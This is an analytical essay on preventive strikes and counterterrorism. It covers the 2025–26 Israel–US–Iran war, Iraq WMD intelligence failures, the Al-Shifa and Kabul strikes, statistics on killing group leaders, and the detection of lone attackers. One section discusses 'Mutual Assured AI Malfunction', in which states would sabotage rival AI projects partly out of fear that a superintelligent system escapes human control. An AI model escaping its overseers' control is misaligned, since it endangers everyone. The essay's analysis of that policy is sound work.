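Iran answered the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 with missiles that killed 28 people in Israel, according to *Assessing the Fallout of Israel-U.S. Strikes on Iran*, a paper by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC. A ceasefire followed, and in October 2025 an article in Lawfare credited the American strikes with setting back the programme and apparently stabilising the conflict. Researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute had expected the pause to lead to a longer war, according to the institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), and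 they were right. In February 2026 Israel and the United States began a war in which they hit nuclear facilities again. They had prepared for it with years of covert work. Hackers had broken into Tehran's traffic cameras and phone networks to track important people's movements, according to *Beyond Defence*, a commentary from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA.

The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April 2026 and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the memorandum soon collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz. On 1 December 2026 the talks were still deadlocked. The US Navy was blockading Iran's ports and escorting tankers, and ships were still hitting mines in the strait, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Iran's security chief had ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad. Trump said in late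 November that any new strike would certainly hit Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, but conceded that the United States had seen no real activity there, Sky News Arabia reported.

### Sabotage between AI rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want rival governments to restrain one another's AI projects by threatening such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They fear that one state will race to build AI far more capable than people, then either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and become able to dominate all other states. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any such attempt by covertly degrading the AI's training, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by destroying data centres. *Superintelligence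 Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a government retaliates for a nuclear attack after an unmistakable event. Under the AI proposal, it must act before the rival finishes, based on its estimate of the rival's progress. The attack is therefore a preventive strike and arises from the same commitment problem.

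The first difficulty is detection. Large data centres are visible from space, but they can also serve ordinary customers, and a better algorithm leaves no trace outside the building. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage and on making data centres more transparent to rivals. Transparency would help, but it may not survive the first attack. Inspectors were due to arrive in Iran on the day the bombs fell, and almost 18 months later they still had not been let in.

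The attacker may also be hard to identify. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a state that suspects sabotage may have several rivals and could punish the wrong one. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make their escalation ladders clear in advance, so that others know which steps they would take in response to what. Rivals would then know what to expect, but the victim of an anonymous attack still wouldn't know whom to blame. Secret sabotage can still cause delay, as Stuxnet did, but it doesn't deter a state that mistakes it for a technical fault.

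Escalation is probably the most serious objection, because the leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Governments have considered bombing the nuclear sites of nuclear-armed rivals, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but have nearly always held back. The exception in Fuhrmann's history is Iraq, which fired Scuds at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 and missed. Proposals for reducing the danger include the same escalation ladders and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Defenders would still have to choose between mild sabotage, which a rich country can repair, and bombing, which might start a war.

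Destroying a data centre would also resemble destroying a reactor in that the engineers and their methods would survive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat computer chips as the counterpart of uranium because they are expensive and slow to replace. But a finished AI system is a file that its owner can copy to another site, so sabotage would have to come before training ended, when the rival has the least evidence of what the project will produce.

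## Strikes and wars launched on mistaken intelligence

The reactors that Israel bombed in Iraq and Syria were real, but the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 largely because of weapons programmes that Saddam Hussein had already given up. Official inquiries in both countries later examined the secret files, so outsiders can trace the mistake almost step by step.

### What the agencies believed about Iraq

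In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade. They were also highly confident that it had biological weapons, and thought it had probably stockpiled 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched for these weapons, found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991, no stocks of biological agents and no substantial chemical stockpile. According to the Arms Control Association, a commission appointed by President George W. Bush and led by former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman told him that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq found that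 the nuclear error came mainly from a purchase of aluminium tubes, the biological error from one informant and the chemical error from satellite pictures of lorries. The agencies had more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, but analysts didn't know how much it had grown, so some of the increase in activity they saw may only have reflected the larger number of photographs.

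Iraq had tried to buy thousands of the tubes in 2001. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while the Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear specialists, thought they were for small artillery rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Centrifuges made from them would have worked so poorly that Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 to produce one bomb a year. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

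The Department of Energy still agreed, for other reasons, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The CIA said it would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. Readers of the estimate saw that most agencies agreed, but could easily miss that these two agencies, the most involved in the centrifuge question, disagreed about the tubes, which were the main evidence.

### Curveball

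The case that Iraq had biological weapons depended on an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He described factories on lorries that made germ weapons. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check his credibility, because its officers thought that was the analysts' job. The Germans would not let the Americans question him.

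Three other informants each gave one report that seemed to confirm the story. One later retracted the report. Officials had already identified another as a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody recalled his report, so it ended up in the October estimate. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the route that Curveball said the lorries took. Analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool them.

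In the autumn of 2002, a German intelligence representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, but that his service would deny saying so. That December, one of the division's officers argued with a weapons analyst about whether to trust Curveball. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, relied on the analyst and wrote a summary that played down the doubts. The Commission concluded that criticism of Curveball became milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy.

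The division chief said that he warned both McLaughlin and the CIA's director, George Tenet, shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Both men said they remembered no such warning. Powell's staff had spent days removing doubtful claims from the speech, but it still included a claim about germ weapons that rested mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The CIA did not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion, and he could not explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at one of the plants.

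### The British version

Britain made similar mistakes with different informants. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence in 2004 and found that warnings about the limited evidence were lost when officials turned secret assessments into a public dossier, according to extracts in the Los Angeles Times (2004). He also criticised the dossier's prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes, RFE/RL (2004) reported.

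The Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, part of Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report, traces the claim to one person who had spoken to MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, through an intermediary. Officials used five of his reports in five separate assessments. One official later said this material had not been crucial to the main judgments but had increased confidence in them.

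Another MI6 source described chemical weapons in glass spheres. A reader pointed out in October 2002 that such weapons did not normally use glass, but that the film *The Rock* had shown nerve agent in glass beads. In June 2003 MI6 met the Iraqi who had supposedly supplied the information. He denied supplying it, and MI6 concluded that its source had lied from the outset, according to BBC News' *Chilcot report*.

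The Iraq Inquiry recorded that Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, reminded a British diplomat in March 2003 that his team still had no clear evidence of weapons. According to The Independent's *Chilcot report*, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which wrote the government's assessments, never examined the possibility that Iraq had none.

### Three reports or one

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret weapon, or odds of 1 to 9. It then receives a report that is four times as likely if the weapon exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 4 to 9, or 31 percent. If two more reports of the same quality arrive from independent sources, the odds rise to 64 to 9, or 88 percent.

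If all three reports come from the same person, however, the second and third add nothing, and the estimate should stay at 31 percent. If he is inventing the story, he would tell it whether or not the weapon existed, so the estimate should go back to 10 percent. A defender who needs to be 45 percent sure before striking, as in the worked example of the decision rule, would strike on three independent reports but not on three from one person.

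The Commission found that CIA analysts often couldn't tell whether a series of reports came from one source or several. Allied services also shared intelligence without naming their sources, so one informant's reports, passed on by several countries, could seem to confirm each other. Errors about one type of weapon also affected judgments about another. One chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq didn't have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds.

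Explaining away contrary evidence has a similar effect. In a memorandum to a senior official, the CIA wrote of the mobile plants that years of fruitless inspections "indicate they are well hidden". But a failed search can't make a weapon more likely to exist, because a search is certain to fail if the weapon doesn't exist and might succeed if it does. If each search had an even chance of finding a real weapon, independently of the others, five failures would reduce an estimate of 88 percent to about 18 percent. The estimate would fall less if the weapons were very well hidden.

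### The price of acting early

Independent reports take time to arrive, so a government that acts early usually has fewer of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspected weapons sites are real, and each independent source gives an alarming report on 80 percent of the real sites and 20 percent of the harmless ones. The government bombs every site on which all the sources so far have given alarming reports.

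| Sources consulted before striking | Real sites hit | Harmless sites hit | Real sites missed | Chance that a given target is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 31% |
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 36 | 64% |
| 3 | 51 | 7 | 49 | 88% |

A government that waits for three sources instead of acting on one hits seven harmless sites instead of 180, but misses 29 more real ones. If all three reports come from the same source, it still hits 180 harmless sites while believing that it has hit seven.

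### Al-Shifa, 1998

A strike can also destroy the evidence that would show whether it was justified. On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. American officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the production of nerve gas. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample from near the factory that had tested positive for a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The missiles destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman.

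The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2001 attacks, looked briefly at this decision. It found that State Department officials believed they had independent confirmation of the link to bin Laden, when they and the White House staff were probably relying on the same report. The White House's senior intelligence official had at first advised getting much better information before considering a strike. But Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, worried about what would happen if he spared the factory and terrorists then released nerve gas in the New York subway.

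No public evidence has since confirmed the American claim. The United States froze the accounts of the factory's owner, Salah Idris, then released them in 1999 rather than defend the decision in court. It also opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation of the site.

Nobody attacked New York with nerve gas from Al-Shifa after the missile strike, but we would expect that whether the missiles had destroyed a weapons plant or a medicine factory. Officials who order a mistaken strike from a distance can therefore go on believing that it worked. Iraq is unusual because the invaders occupied the whole country and searched it.

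### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport. Three days later, officers in Qatar looking for the next attacker tracked a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The officers decided he was carrying a bomb and fired a missile as he arrived home.

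The strike killed ten people, including Ahmadi, three of his children and a cousin, according to CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians in war. Seven of the dead were children, three of them aged two or three. CBS News reported that video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed.

The military at first presented the strike as a success. It said that it had stopped an imminent attack, and cited further explosions after the strike as a sign that the car had held explosives. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, called the strike righteous. Reporters reconstructed Ahmadi's day from interviews and security-camera footage, and the military admitted its mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike.

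The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, then led a 45-day investigation and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reported that he also said he had weeks to study data that the officers had to judge in hours.

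If officers interpret each stop during eight hours of surveillance in light of their first suspicion, the stops are no more independent as evidence than Curveball's hundred reports. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised Said's remedies as modest and argued that it is hard to treat such errors as honest mistakes of the moment. That criticism seems right, because the officers' working methods would have misled them on other days too.

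### The errors of waiting

Defenders of early action reply that mistaken intelligence can also lead a state not to act. The United States did not expect Japan to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941. In 1973, Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better long-range weapons, and explained away the troops massing at the Suez Canal. American agencies missed the plot behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Israeli commanders believed that Hamas did not want a major war before it attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people.

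This reply shows that a policy of always waiting is also dangerous. But the mistakes of 1973 and 2023 resemble the one over Iraq, since in each case analysts had a settled view and reinterpreted whatever contradicted it. Making governments readier to strike only changes which mistakes they make, without correcting this habit. For example, after the 1991 Gulf War, American analysts discovered that they had badly underestimated Saddam's nuclear programme. The Commission found that this experience strongly influenced them, and by 2002 they were worried about being surprised again.

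The intelligence failures over the 2001 plot and Iraq call for different remedies. In 2001, each agency held information that the others lacked. Over Iraq, according to the Commission, the problem was that most analysts thought the same thing. Sharing more information helps in the first situation, but it can make the second worse if everyone receives the same bad report.

A government that fears it is missing an attack can also take precautions instead of striking. The Americans could have put Pearl Harbor on full alert, and Israel could have moved more troops to the Gaza border. Such measures do little harm if the threat turns out to be false, so they need much less evidence than a strike. Even so, Israel's expensive mobilisation in May 1973, for an attack that didn't come, made its leaders slower to mobilise in October.

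### What inquiries can establish

An inquiry has the advantage of access to evidence. The WMD Commission had access to all the documents behind the agencies' judgments on Iraq, reviewed thousands of pages and interviewed hundreds of officials. It could therefore compare what analysts knew with much of what they told the government, though it saw only a limited selection of the president's daily intelligence briefings. Few historians or statisticians can make that comparison for such a recent decision.

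Inquiries are less reliable about motives. The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had distorted the assessments, and the analysts all denied that it had. But analysts also said the approaching war had made them assume the worst, and people rarely admit giving in to pressure. Carnegie Endowment (2005) objected that until the White House's full role was known, nobody could tell whether the agencies needed more pushing or had already had too much. In Britain, Butler found no sign that officials had slanted the secret assessments. Governments also decide how much the public sees. Said released only a one-page summary of his findings on Kabul and did not share the specific intelligence, according to The Intercept (2021).

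The largest gap in the evidence comes from how cases are selected. Governments usually order inquiries after public disasters, so correct estimates get less thorough investigation. The inquiries show that relying on one informant misled the agencies over Iraq, but to learn how dangerous the practice is in general, we would also need to know how often a single informant is right. Successful operations often remain secret, as do some mistakes. Al-Shifa never had a full public inquiry, and Said might not have investigated the Kabul strike if reporters had been unable to reach Ahmadi's family.

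## Killing leaders and dismantling networks: what the statistics show

Official inquiries examine one decision at a time, so they can't show how often a method works. But governments have killed or captured the leaders of armed groups hundreds of times, enough for researchers to compare outcomes. Removing leaders to weaken a group is called leadership decapitation. In network targeting, soldiers or police use information from each raid or arrest to find more of the group's members, and repeat the process quickly. The statistics mostly cover top leaders, while much of the evidence on network targeting comes from the American campaign in Iraq.

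### The cycle of raids in Iraq

When General Stanley McChrystal took command of American counterterrorism forces in 2003, they were hunting former officials of Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. Shultz (2018), in *The Irreducible Minimum*, describes why this approach failed against al-Qaeda in Iraq, a web of cells that included bomb workshops, financiers and media centres. The group depended less on its top leaders than on its many mid-level commanders and managers. McChrystal's task force carried out only 18 raids in August 2004, too few to matter. It then reorganised its work around five steps:

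1. Find: an informant, a prisoner or an intercepted call gives analysts a starting point, such as a house or a phone.
2. Fix: drones watch the place and follow cars from it until officers know exactly where their target is.
3. Finish: soldiers capture or kill the target.
4. Exploit: specialists search the phones, computers and papers from the site and question the prisoners.
5. Analyse: analysts work out who else belongs to the network, which gives them the next starting points.

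*Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008) calls the last two steps the main effort. The raiders normally preferred capturing people to killing them, because prisoners could explain how the group worked. Drone cameras have a narrow field of view, which makes them poor at searching large areas, so the leads saved the task force much blind searching. Even so, it took more than 600 hours of surveillance to find and kill the group's leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, in June 2006.

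Leads expire because the rest of a cell soon learns of a raid and can move. Early in the war, units could wait days for crucial intelligence, and McChrystal said this gave targets time to flee (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011). One organisation might find a target, another raid the house and a third question the prisoners, and each handover took time. McChrystal put people from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies in the same room as the officers running the raids. Collins, in *Dismantling al-Qaida in Iraq*, also credits better interrogation and a larger effort to search captured documents.

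An example with invented figures shows how much speed can matter. Suppose each successful raid yields two leads, each lead has a 10 percent chance per day of going stale, and 70 percent of raids on good leads succeed. If the task force acts on leads after one day, each success produces about 1.3 more, and ten initial successes lead to about 32 in the fifth round. If it takes a week, each success produces only about 0.7 more, and the fifth round has about one success.

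Before a raid, however, Flynn and colleagues recommend watching a target for longer to discover more of the network, at the risk of losing him. Speed matters less at this stage than after the raid, because a group that doesn't know it is being watched has no reason to change its habits.

By August 2006 the task force was carrying out 300 raids a month, a pace it kept up into 2009. McChrystal wanted to remove managers faster than the group could replace them, and to leave it with younger, less experienced ones.

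### Did the raids reduce the violence?

Weekly violent incidents in Iraq rose above 1,400 in September 2006, peaked at nearly 1,800 in the summer of 2007 and fell below 200 by the end of 2009. The raids had therefore reached full pace about a year before the peak. Their effect may have built up slowly, and the commanders told Shultz they saw the group weakening before the public figures improved. But they were judging their own work, and McChrystal admitted he could not know how many managers there were to remove.

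In 2007 the United States also sent 30,000 more troops and adopted a new strategy of holding the areas it cleared. In the Awakening, Sunni tribesmen turned against al-Qaeda, and their force eventually numbered more than 90,000. Research that Shultz quotes concluded that without the tribesmen, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the extra troops left. So nobody can credit the raids with the whole decline, though they may have helped the tribesmen by weakening al-Qaeda.

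In 2010, American and Iraqi forces killed or captured 26 leaders of the Islamic State of Iraq, including the top two. The survivors chose Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi as leader. They were able to recruit from the Awakening because the Iraqi government had promised Awakening fighters jobs but given them to fewer than 10,000. American troops left at the end of 2011. In 2014 the group, which renamed itself the Islamic State that year, captured Mosul after routing some 60,000 soldiers and police in six days.

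General Raymond Odierno had described the group in 2009 as at the "irreducible minimum", still able to mount occasional attacks. Keeping it there required continued raids and a political settlement, but Iraq got neither. Flynn and colleagues had warned in 2008 that such operations could allow time for a settlement but could not win the war.

### Do groups that lose their leaders end sooner?

In an influential early study published in 2009, the political scientist Jenna Jordan examined 298 cases in which a group lost a leader and found that the removal succeeded in only 17 percent, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Of the groups that lost a leader between 1945 and 2004, 53 percent fell apart, compared with 70 percent of groups that kept their leaders, according to The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011). Older, larger and religious groups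 were the most resistant. Jordan also warned that surviving groups may become more lethal under younger, more radical leaders, The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported.

Three years later, Price reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Targeting Top Terrorists*. He studied 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008 and 204 cases in which governments killed or captured one of their leaders. He used a survival model, the kind medical researchers use to compare death rates among patients. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end, depending on how long he assumed the effect lasted.

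The two studies disagree more about the comparison than about the facts. By Price's account, Jordan tested whether a group ended within two years of losing its leader. In Price's data, governments removed leaders 204 times, and 40 groups ended within two years. That is about 20 percent of removals, close to Jordan's 17 percent. Price calls this a success because groups that kept their leaders took even longer to end.

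Comparisons between groups that lost a leader and groups that did not depend heavily on which groups are included. A government needs time to find a leader, so many of the groups that never lose one collapsed before anyone found them. Suppose 100 of 200 groups fall apart in their first year with their leaders untouched. Of the other 100, half lose a leader, and 30 of those 50 eventually end, compared with 20 of the 50 that keep theirs. Losing a leader has raised the share that end from 40 to 60 percent. But a researcher who includes the early failures will find that 120 of the 150 groups that kept their leaders ended, or 80 percent, and conclude that removing leaders helps groups survive.

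Price reduced this problem by including only groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal, or that appeared on major powers' lists of terrorist groups. His model also takes account of how old each group was when it lost its leader. His comparison is therefore the fairer one, although his raw counts show a smaller gap than the model does:

| Kind of group | Ended, after losing a leader | Ended, without losing one |
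|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 members | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100–999 members | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000–10,000 members | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 members | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Left-wing | 49 of 55 (89%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| Religious | 17 of 36 (47%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| All 207 groups | 93 of 131 (71%) | 44 of 76 (58%) |

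Price found no significant difference between large and small groups, but he had only 20 groups with more than 10,000 members, so he could easily have missed a difference. Age mattered much more. In his model, losing a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending by e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is its age in years. The multiplier is almost nine for a new group and about four for a ten-year-old one. He concluded that the effect may disappear at around twenty years, although his formula still gives a doubling at that age. His conclusion presumably reflects the uncertainty of the estimate for groups that old.

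Price also disagreed with Jordan about religious groups, claiming that they are almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end after losing a leader. That seems to misdescribe his result, since 47 percent of the religious groups that lost a leader ended, against 64 percent of the nationalist ones. The result more likely means that losing a leader raises the risk of ending almost five times as much for a religious group as for a nationalist one. Religious groups started with about a quarter of the nationalists' risk, so the loss would make the two groups' risks roughly equal. Religious groups can therefore be hard to destroy, as Jordan found, and also unusually dependent on their leaders, as Price argued.

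### Comparing hits with near misses

A group that is already falling apart has more informers, which makes its leader easier to catch. If the group ends soon afterwards, it might have ended anyway, and a survival model can't fully correct for this. Price checked by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, and found that their groups were 2.5 times more likely to end. This is somewhat reassuring, but he had fewer than twenty such deaths, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

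Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* instead compares successful attempts on leaders with failed ones. A government decides when to attack a leader, but luck plays a large part in whether he dies. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's coffee. He drank at least half of it but was only slightly ill. If luck decides the outcome, then campaigns in which the attempt failed show what would have happened in the others had the leader survived.

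Johnston studied 118 attempts to remove guerrilla leaders in 90 wars between 1975 and 2003. Governments succeeded in 46 of them, or 39 percent. A war was about 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when attempts only failed. The government was also about 32 points more likely to win, give or take roughly 14. These effects are large, since governments won in only about 5 percent of the war years he studied. But because most attempts fail, each one raises the government's chance of winning by only about 12 points on average (0.39 × 32).

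Comparing successful attempts with failed ones could mislead if failures made things worse, for example by angering the public, because successes would then look good only by contrast. Johnston therefore also compared years with attempts to similar years without any. Successes still helped by almost 30 points, and failures made little difference. This is fairly good evidence against the common fear that attacks on leaders backfire, at least for the outcome of a war.

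Johnston's design depends on the assumption that luck decided which attempts succeeded. Campaigns with successful and failed attempts were similar in the government's wealth, army size and distance from the fighting, though successful governments tended to rule larger populations. The method of attack could also bias the comparison, because raids succeeded 64 percent of the time and bombs only 29 percent, and a government that can send soldiers into a rebel camp may already be winning. When Johnston controlled for the method, his estimate of the effect on victory barely changed.

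His findings on violence are less solid. With few controls, he found no significant effect on the number of attacks or deaths. The estimated drop in attacks was about half once he controlled for the region and the method of attack, and about 80 percent once he also controlled for the previous year's level. If luck determined which attempts succeeded, adding controls should not change the estimate so much. The study has only about 100 observations, so the true effect on violence could be much smaller than his preferred figures.

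### Different outcomes, different answers

Jordan and Price measured whether groups ended, while Johnston measured whether governments won and how much violence there was. A group can survive while becoming less dangerous. Johnston cites the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman's observation that Israel's earlier targeted killings made Hamas attacks less deadly but more frequent. Whether that policy succeeded depends on whether the aim was to reduce deaths or attacks.

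Jordan, in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014), attributed a group's survival to a bureaucracy that can replace its leader and a community that supports it. Her later book adds ideology and draws on more than 1,000 removals in 180 groups, according to Texas National Security Review's *No Silver Bullets*. She expected Osama bin Laden's death in 2011 to do al-Qaeda little lasting harm. Price also expected a limited effect, because the group was over twenty years old, though he noted that al-Qaeda took six weeks to name a successor. War on the Rocks criticised Jordan's book for neglecting how such deaths affected al-Qaeda's daily operations, where a temporary effect would appear.

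None of this evidence directly tests the raids in Iraq. Price and Johnston left out mid-level commanders because they could not reliably identify them from public sources, but McChrystal argued that these were the people who mattered.

### Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran

Israel has killed leaders at an unusual rate since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It killed Hamas's political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, in Tehran in July 2024, and Israeli soldiers killed his successor, Yahya Sinwar, in Gaza that October. Hamas replaced them, went on fighting and held hostages for another year. Hamas was more than 35 years old and had a bureaucracy and deep local support, so both Jordan's theory and Price's age effect predict that it would survive.

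Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, was just as old, but its losses came much faster. In September 2024 Israel blew up thousands of its members' pagers and radios. Ten days later it killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and within another week his expected successor. In November, Hezbollah dropped its demand that Israel first stop fighting in Gaza and accepted a ceasefire. The campaign looks more like network targeting than the removal of one man, because Israel disabled the communications and the middle ranks at the same time. But Israel also invaded southern Lebanon and bombed Hezbollah's missile stores, so we can't tell how much the killings contributed to the ceasefire.

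The killing of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026 has no equivalent in these data sets, because Iran is a state with an established way to replace him. Iran retaliated within the hour, so his death did not disable its forces, though it may have affected the government later.

### Counting the civilians

The statistical studies provide little information about harm to bystanders. Price's data count a bombing that kills a leader and his neighbours the same as an arrest that harms no one else. Johnston's measure of violence combines the deaths of civilians, soldiers and insurgents.

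Even basic counts are disputed. In 2016 the US government said that its 473 strikes outside active war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed 64 to 116 civilians. It acknowledged that independent organisations' estimates ranged from about 200 to about 900. Part of the gap comes from disagreement over who was a fighter. The New York Times reported in 2012 that officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless later evidence cleared them, but the government denied this in 2016. Governments can watch a site from the air and intercept calls, but they seldom visit it. Reporters and local monitors can interview families, who may not know or say that a relative was a fighter. The US military's first count after the 2021 Kabul strike was badly wrong.

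Casualty counts are similarly disputed in Gaza. The territory's health ministry said that an Israeli strike in July 2024 aimed at Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military chief, killed at least 90 people. The ministry's totals do not separate fighters from civilians, and Israel says the ministry is unreliable because Hamas runs it. Deif died, so a study of leaders would count the strike as a success, but it would leave out the other deaths needed to judge whether the strike was worthwhile.

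### Which groups are vulnerable

The evidence that removing a leader weakens a group is strongest for young groups that depend on one person's authority. Peru's Shining Path declined sharply after police captured its founder, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992. He had trained nobody to take command. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo lost more than 90 percent of its members in the 1990s after its leader was arrested. The evidence is much weaker for old organisations with clear succession rules and popular support. An NDU Press review (2023) of Jordan's book calls such groups poor targets if the aim is to reduce future threats.

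Drug cartels are violent and secret like terrorist groups, but Price argues that the money attracts a steady stream of replacements, which is another reason cartels are poor targets. The death of the Colombian trafficker Pablo Escobar in 1993 did not seriously damage the cocaine trade, and a leaked 2010 report by US Customs and Border Protection found that removing key cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade. Removing a leader could also increase killing if his lieutenants or rivals fight over the business, and a government should count that harm too.

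Price found no reliable difference between killing and capturing a leader in how much they shortened a group's life. Where police can reach the leader, then, they don't need to kill him to get that effect. An arrest also gives them a prisoner to question and avoids harming the neighbours.

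## Stopping lone attackers: stings and threat assessment

Network targeting works because each arrest leads to more suspects, but a lone attacker has no cell for police to trace or infiltrate. He may also break no law until shortly before he strikes. Police use two other methods against lone attackers. In a sting, an undercover agent or informant offers a suspect help or a dummy weapon, and police arrest him when he tries to carry out the attack. In behavioural threat assessment, a team gathers reports of warning behaviour, judges how far a person has moved towards violence and intervenes, often without an arrest. Both methods depend on first identifying the right person in a very large population.

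### Why testing everyone fails

Suppose 10 people in a population of a million will attack, and police have a test that flags 90 percent of attackers and clears 99 percent of everyone else. If they test the whole population, they will flag 9 of the 10 attackers and about 10,000 harmless people. A flagged person has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being an attacker.

Retesting the flagged people with a different test of the same quality would leave about 8 attackers and 100 harmless people, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. If both tests flag people for angry posts, they will wrongly flag the same people, much as several reports from one informant misled analysts about Iraq.

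No real test is this good, partly because supposed warning signs are common. *The Base Rate Study* surveyed 2,108 members of the public. About 23 percent knew of someone else's extremist ideology, and 7.8 percent had witnessed a direct threat of extremist violence. At that rate, 78,000 people in a million could report such a threat, though many of them might be describing the same person.

Tips shrink the group that police examine and raise the share of attackers in it. Suppose friends, relatives and teachers report 500 people for talking about an attack, and that 6 of the 10 attackers are among them. The other 494 were joking, boasting or angry. The table applies the same test to this group, to everyone, and to an invented group in between.

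| Group tested | Size | Attackers in it | Attackers flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| People who post extremist material | 10,000 | 8 | 7.2 | 100 | 7% |
| People reported for talking of an attack | 500 | 6 | 5.4 | 5 | 52% |

Police who rely on tips get these better odds but miss the four attackers whom nobody reported. The last row is also too optimistic. People who have talked about an attack look more like attackers than the general public does, so the test would probably clear fewer of the harmless ones.

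### How often somebody knew

Tips can help only if attackers reveal something, and many do. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor terrorism. In 64 percent of cases, family or friends knew that the person specifically intended to engage in terrorism, and in 79 percent others knew of the person's extremist beliefs. RUSI (2016), a London defence research institute, found a lower rate in its European data, where 46 percent of lone actors had leaked their views or intentions. It also found that 34 percent had visibly changed their behaviour, including half of the religiously inspired attackers but only 15 percent of the right-wing ones.

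The gap between 64 and 46 percent may reflect different samples and different definitions of leaking. Both studies rely on what reporters and courts later uncovered, so the true figures could be higher. The studies measure how often attackers talked beforehand, but police need to know how often people who talk go on to attack. In the example above, 6 in 10 attackers had talked, but only 6 in 500 of the people reported for talking were attackers.

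Schools offer the clearest evidence that reporting can work. The U.S. Secret Service (2021) examined 67 plots against American schools that were disrupted between 2006 and 2018. In every case a bystander, often another student, had noticed something worrying and reported it. These cases are good evidence that students hear about plots in time to stop them. But the 100 percent figure partly reflects the sample, which could not include plots that nobody reported because those either became attacks or faded away unnoticed.

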